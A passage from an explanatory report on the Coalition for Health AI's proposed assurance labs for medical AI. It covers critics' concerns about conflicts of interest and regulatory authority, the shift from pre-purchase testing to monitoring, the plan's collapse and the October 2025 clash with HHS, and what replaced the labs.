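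On market entry, CHAI replied that its labs would not be part of the government's regulatory processes. That was true in 2024, and no law required anyone to use them. CHAI was also not the only group in the field. *We can vet your bot, for a fee* (Reader, Schumaker and Payne, 2024) describes several coalitions competing to set standards, and a plan by the chipmaker Nvidia and the medical AI company Aidoc to write their own. A start-up that disliked CHAI could go to another group, although Microsoft and Duke were involved in more than one of these efforts.

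Brett Meeks ran the Health Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group for people who work with health information technology. He criticised private regulation for nearly the opposite reason, saying it can be hard to force a market to adopt new standards. If he was right, CHAI's labs were more likely to be ignored than to become gatekeepers.

The lawmakers could reply that a private certificate becomes hard to avoid once officials appear to favour it. POLITICO's profile reports that as CHAI's influence grew, it attracted members who valued its perceived sway with regulators. Califf and Deputy Secretary Palm had endorsed assurance labs, and the head of HHS's civil rights office regularly spoke at CHAI events. HHS also hoped to use federal policy to build confidence in AI tools. None of this gave CHAI control of the market, but it made it reasonable to predict that CHAI would gain control. HHS could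 have answered that concern by promising that no federal programme would require or reward a CHAI certificate. Trump administration officials later went much further than a prediction, writing in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that Biden's HHS had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups.

### Critics who wanted more from the government

Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to Trump, shared the distrust of industry but drew different conclusions. He wrote that "many institutions qualified to evaluate medical AI are themselves AI developers", and he wanted the FDA to have the main role, with the highly trained staff that Califf said it needed. He was not enthusiastic about regulation in general, and he warned that officials might give in to "emotionally compelling and sensationalistic claims" about AI.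 He accepted assurance labs if companies could choose whether to use them, and he thought software should eventually do much of the testing.

His position is more complete than the lawmakers' because he says who should do the work if CHAI does not. But Congress was unlikely to pay for the extra staff.

Some doctors and patient advocates were more worried about patients than about start-ups. They told POLITICO that certification was unlikely to detect how AI could mislead doctors and would encourage hospitals to adopt risky tools faster. On this view, a lab that passes every company's tools is as bad as one that favours its owner. They wanted the government to do more.

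Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, preferred government-regulated clinical trials at several sites, including some outside the large academic centres, with the tool adjusted further at each hospital that installed it. Anderson replied that the labs would be cheaper because they would test models on retrospective data, meaning records that hospitals had already collected. He added that small rural health systems could become labs too, and that CHAI planned toolkits to help members monitor models and adjust them to their own patients.

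Anderson was right about the cost, but old records cannot answer Nemati's main question. They can show that a sepsis tool would have raised an alarm six hours before a doctor noticed the illness, but not whether a nurse would have acted on the alarm or whether the patient would have lived. CHAI did plan to study how staff used tools in practice, which would have helped answer that question. A trial that compares wards with and without the tool can measure deaths directly, though the developer may have changed the model before the results arrive.

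## Where the two sides parted and what the record shows

The national network of labs never opened, so there is no record of how it would have treated start-ups. But the actions of HHS, CHAI and hospitals since 2024 are relevant to four disputed points: whether labs would have decided which products reached the market, whether hospitals that build AI could judge it fairly, who had legal authority over the labs, and whether hospitals needed AI products to be tested before purchase or monitored afterwards.

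### When a voluntary test becomes a gate

A lab's power over a start-up depends mostly on how many customers insist on its report. Suppose a start-up could sell a sepsis predictor to 100 hospitals at $40,000 a year each, or $4 million a year. It is free to skip the lab test, but it then loses every hospital that insists on one. Tripathi had left open whether the labs would be private, public-private or certified by the government, and the revenue a start-up would lose by skipping the test could be very different in each case.

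With purely private labs, perhaps 15 of the hospitals would ask for a report. Refusing would cost the start-up at most $600,000 a year, and it could still sell to the other 85 by letting them try the tool themselves. In a public-private partnership, HHS might help design the tests and recommend them. No law would change, but a hospital's lawyers might not want to explain why it had bought a tool without the recommended test. If 60 hospitals asked for a report, refusing would cost up to $2.4 million a year. If HHS certified the labs, Medicare paid hospitals more for using tested tools, and 95 hospitals then asked for a report, a start-up that refused could sell to only five.

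These numbers are invented, and the ranking could change. Government certification might matter little if Medicare ignored it, while private labs could become unavoidable if large insurers demanded their reports. But Tripathi's own office provides a precedent, since its voluntary certification of health record software is almost compulsory in practice.

Even a compulsory test would not necessarily let established companies keep out their rivals. If 30 labs ran the same test, the start-up could choose one with no competing product. It would be in trouble if most hospitals wanted a report and the only lab with enough sepsis records belonged to a hospital that sold its own predictor. The lawmakers' prediction depended on both conditions, and they had much better evidence of conflicts of interest than of hospitals insisting on a report.

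No federal rule appears ever to have required a lab's approval. Tripathi's transparency rule required disclosure, and the HHS strategic plan only raised the possibility of incentives and further rules. There is some evidence of informal pressure, but it is second-hand and concerns CHAI membership rather than a lab's certificate. According to Gizmodo, HHS deputy secretary Jim O'Neill said in 2025 that industry officials had told him start-ups felt they needed to join CHAI.

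A trusted report could also have helped the start-up. Mello (2025), in *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, told a House subcommittee that the main problem in the US market was low uptake of AI, not a shortage of innovation, and that the low uptake was largely due to a lack of trust. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* reports that David Newman, head of virtual care at Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres, had 22 emails from AI companies in his inbox and did not know whether anyone had validated their products. An unknown company with a good tool would benefit from attaching a lab report to its email.

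### Labs at hospitals that build AI

The conflict of interest that the lawmakers saw at the Mayo Clinic has grown since 2024. By August 2025 Mayo had developed nearly 100 algorithms, and the FDA had cleared one of them, which detects a weak heart from an electrocardiogram, for commercial use (Minnesota Star Tribune, *Inside Mayo Clinic’s push to become health care’s AI powerhouse*, 2025). In June 2026 Mayo and Microsoft announced that they were building an advanced medical model together (Olsen, *Mayo’s latest AI bet*, 2026). In November Mayo Clinic Platform, the arm whose lab CHAI had been certifying, launched a chatbot that helps clinicians with diagnosis and care decisions in more than 35 specialties (Vaidya and Hughes, *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*, 2026).

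Within a year or two, a hospital can start competing with the companies whose products it tests, so a certifier would have to keep checking labs for conflicts of interest after approving them.

Anderson told Axios in late 2024 that the labs should not have "commercial entanglements with the vendor" whose model they were validating. That wording would exclude a lab that owned shares in the vendor but not a lab that sold a rival product, which was the lawmakers' main concern. The stricter rule he described to POLITICO, against any commercial opportunity to benefit, would have excluded both.

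CHAI's later partnership with the company BeeKeeperAI suggests a way to test AI models on hospitals' data without letting the hospitals evaluate them. The medical schools at Mount Sinai and Morehouse supplied patient records with identifying details removed, and BeeKeeperAI ran different vendors' heart failure models on them in a secure computing environment. Someone still has to check that the records are a fair test for every product.

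*Misaligned by design*, an article on AI in European primary care, proposes giving the work to bodies that already have a public mandate. Medicines agencies, the organisations that certify medical devices under EU law, and networks of research clinics would form regional test sites independent of the vendors. That would resolve most of the conflict of interest, but the American equivalent would need public money and probably new legal powers.

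### Who had legal authority

In June 2024, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA, who was still a federal liaison on CHAI's board, said the agency lacked authority to regulate assurance labs. Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*, which reports the interview, adds that the labs were not yet part of the official regulatory process.

This statement is strong evidence against the claim that the FDA had already handed its powers to CHAI, since a lab's report had no official status. But it also supports the lawmakers' worry about accountability. If a lab had used unsuitable patient records to make a start-up's tool look bad, the start-up could not have asked the FDA to overrule it.

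Tripathi's office could not have filled this gap in supervision, because it had no power to license laboratories. But HHS could have used Medicare incentives to give the labs more influence before any agency had clear authority to supervise them. HHS should have settled who would supervise the labs before its leaders promoted them.

### Testing before purchase and monitoring afterwards

Studies of a widely used sepsis tool show why a single central test is not enough. *The potential for artificial intelligence to transform healthcare* cites several studies that found that the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictor from a large maker of hospital record software, performed differently across sites and got worse over time. A test before purchase could have revealed the differences between sites if the lab had records from enough hospitals, but it could not have detected the later decline.

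At a conference in October 2024, FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that people who want to know whether their AI works must validate it where they use it, but that he did not know of "a single health system in the U.S." capable of doing so, Axios reports. Newman's employer had a committee to vet new products and a data team to validate them, and he said the work took a lot of resources and still relied on outside studies. Even Mayo has found that maintaining clinical AI costs far more than it expected, according to *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026).

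Besides their financial problem, small hospitals have too few cases to tell reliably whether a tool has gotten worse. In the earlier example, the tool catches 16 of the community hospital's 20 sepsis cases. If its detection rate fell from 80% to 70%, it would catch about 14. The hospital could not conclude much from this, because a tool that still worked as well as ever would catch 14 or fewer about one time in five by chance. If ten similar hospitals pooled their results, they would see about 140 catches out of 200 instead of the expected 160. Chance alone would produce a result that low less than one time in a thousand.

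Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute has proposed a similar plan, in which hospitals would keep their AI data locally and send key results in a standard form to central databases (Paragon Health Institute, *Kev Coleman Quoted in Inside Health Policy*, 2025). Pooled results can hide a tool's failure at one hospital if it works well at nine others. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, therefore recommends reporting results for each site as well as the pooled average. Ratwani, Classen and Longhurst (2024), in *The Compelling Need for Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight*, argue that developers and users should share responsibility for testing and certification.

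The critics who stressed local conditions were largely right about central testing, but their criticism applies less to the original proposal. Shah and colleagues wanted labs to provide ongoing assessment as well as an initial test, but CHAI decided to certify pre-deployment labs first. A national body that collected results from many hospitals would still be useful, particularly to small hospitals.

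### How the lab plan ended

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the beginning of President Trump's second term. He attributed this to a series of conversations rather than a single decision. In one, a hospital he described as among the best resourced in the country said it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Doctors and nurses also turned out to care more about monitoring tools already in use than about testing them before purchase, the opposite of what CHAI had expected. Anderson now regards the labs as a misstep.

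CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025. On 3 June, Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead", and he later described the change as a matter of "naming conventions". That description is hard to accept, because helping a hospital manage its AI is a different service from independently testing a vendor's product.

The new scheme relied on vetted companies that CHAI called assurance resource providers. BeeKeeperAI tested models, but most of the others sold software for managing AI inside a hospital. One of them, Signal1, tracks a hospital's AI tools and can produce CHAI's model card as one of its reports. Anderson said that many of these companies had been among the 32 or so interested in the labs. But Signal1's chief operating officer knew little about the labs, and two other providers said they had joined CHAI only in spring 2025.

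In October 2025, *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review reported that CHAI had "certified two assurance labs", months after the plan had supposedly ended. The two were probably BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, which Gizmodo named that month as certified assurance resource providers. They offered a test that hospitals could ask developers to take before a purchase, so "lab" was a reasonable description. But two was far fewer than the 30 or so labs Anderson had planned. There is no sign that CHAI ever finished certifying the labs at Mayo and UMass Memorial.

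CHAI has since dropped the certified label too. In February 2026 Signal1 told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had asked the companies to stop calling themselves certified while it rebranded the scheme, which is now a broader "Partner Program". One start-up said that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Nobody has disclosed the terms. If any of those start-ups are also vetted partners, CHAI earns more when the companies it recommends sell more.

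### The attack of October 2025

CHAI thought it was on good terms with the new administration. It had met the transition team days after the election, and Anderson attended the launch of Trump's AI plan at the White House in July 2025. Then O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused CHAI in the Washington Examiner of acting as a regulator on behalf of large technology companies and hospitals. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised the article on 8 October and warned against letting CHAI "build a regulatory cartel", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

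Their central claim was that Biden's HHS "gave CHAI and its Big Tech backers the power to regulate" start-ups. The article cites no rule, order or contract that did so. O'Neill himself contradicted this when he told POLITICO that CHAI had no regulatory authority and that he wanted to correct "the perception" that it was a regulator. The article also called CHAI "a top candidate" to carry out audits that HHS was planning. HHS had considered independent audits, but its strategic plan did not choose an auditor.

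The claim about legal power is therefore false. A milder complaint, that CHAI appeared to have the government's backing, would have been fair, because two federal officials had sat on its board and senior officials had praised its plans. Anderson also made use of the connection when he listed interest from HHS among the "really exciting" things about CHAI in a January 2025 podcast, transcribed in Orrick's *The Download* (2025).

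Anderson wrote to members that CHAI had "no regulatory mission or role". He had also said that CHAI did not lobby, which is hard to reconcile with POLITICO's report, cited by Gizmodo, that CHAI hired a former health care aide to Senator Mike Crapo in 2025 to lobby officials.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the technology companies CHAI's critics had complained about most, left the coalition after the attack, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft stepped down from its board. Fierce Healthcare links their departure to the article but does not give the companies' reasons. Anderson said that no health care providers had left and that several had joined, including Emory and the University of Texas. The hospitals that build AI thus remained members.

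O'Neill and Makary have since left their posts too. News of O'Neill's departure came in February 2026, and Makary resigned in May, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Leadership Shakeup* (2026). There is no sign that HHS has changed its position on CHAI.

### What replaced the labs

CHAI's most influential work since the labs may be its guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, describes the recommendations. The guidance calls for hospitals to request model cards and information about bias from vendors, test tools on local data, audit them regularly for bias, train their staff and report safety problems confidentially to independent organisations. This puts most of the work on the hospital, which suits a large academic centre better than a small rural hospital. If the Joint Commission made the guidance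 a condition of accreditation, hospitals would find it much harder to ignore than a lab's certificate.

Other organisations have taken up testing and certification. In the second half of 2025, URAC, a health care accreditor, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, announced programmes to certify AI practices. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a lab to validate AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. Fierce Healthcare considers the lab close to CHAI's original idea but smaller and better defined. The Heart Association runs no hospitals, so it avoids Mayo's particular conflict.

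With several certifiers, no single one can easily control the market. But a hospital comparing two products may again find that they passed different tests, which was one of the problems the labs were meant to solve.

Olsen's *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (2026) reports that when HHS asked the health sector for its views on AI, the responses still included requests for help evaluating tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that federal and industry leaders at a business roundtable in July called for public and private coordination. That is close to what Tripathi had wanted, although the leaders were not endorsing his labs.

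CHAI has meanwhile moved into new areas. In July 2026 it launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In August it set up a group on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, Hughes reports in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (2026).

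While federal regulation stalls, some states are doing their own testing in sandboxes, where companies try out AI under supervision and often with some rules relaxed. Anderson said in December that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). CHAI's leaders had proposed the labs three years earlier to provide that kind of proof.

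### Tripathi at the Mayo Clinic

Mayo hired Tripathi as its chief AI implementation officer in April 2025, less than three months after he left office, according to STAT News' *Mayo Clinic taps former Biden administration official to oversee its use of AI* (2025). Mayo helped found CHAI, so people who already suspected that HHS was too close to the coalition will find the move uncomfortable. But there is no evidence that Tripathi was discussing a job with Mayo in 2024, and the hire does not show why he supported the labs.

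His new job is largely the local work that a central lab cannot do. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*, Mayo has more than 500 models in various stages of deployment, and his team helps decide when the evidence for a model is strong enough to use it with patients, how Mayo will monitor it and who will be responsible for it. Most hospitals could not afford a team to do this work.

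In his first interview in the post, in August 2025, Tripathi told the Minnesota Star Tribune that people should fear the unintended consequences of technology "that isn't appropriately managed". He said Mayo gave developers freedom at the start and set guardrails as a tool neared completion. He does not appear to have commented publicly on CHAI or assurance labs since leaving office.
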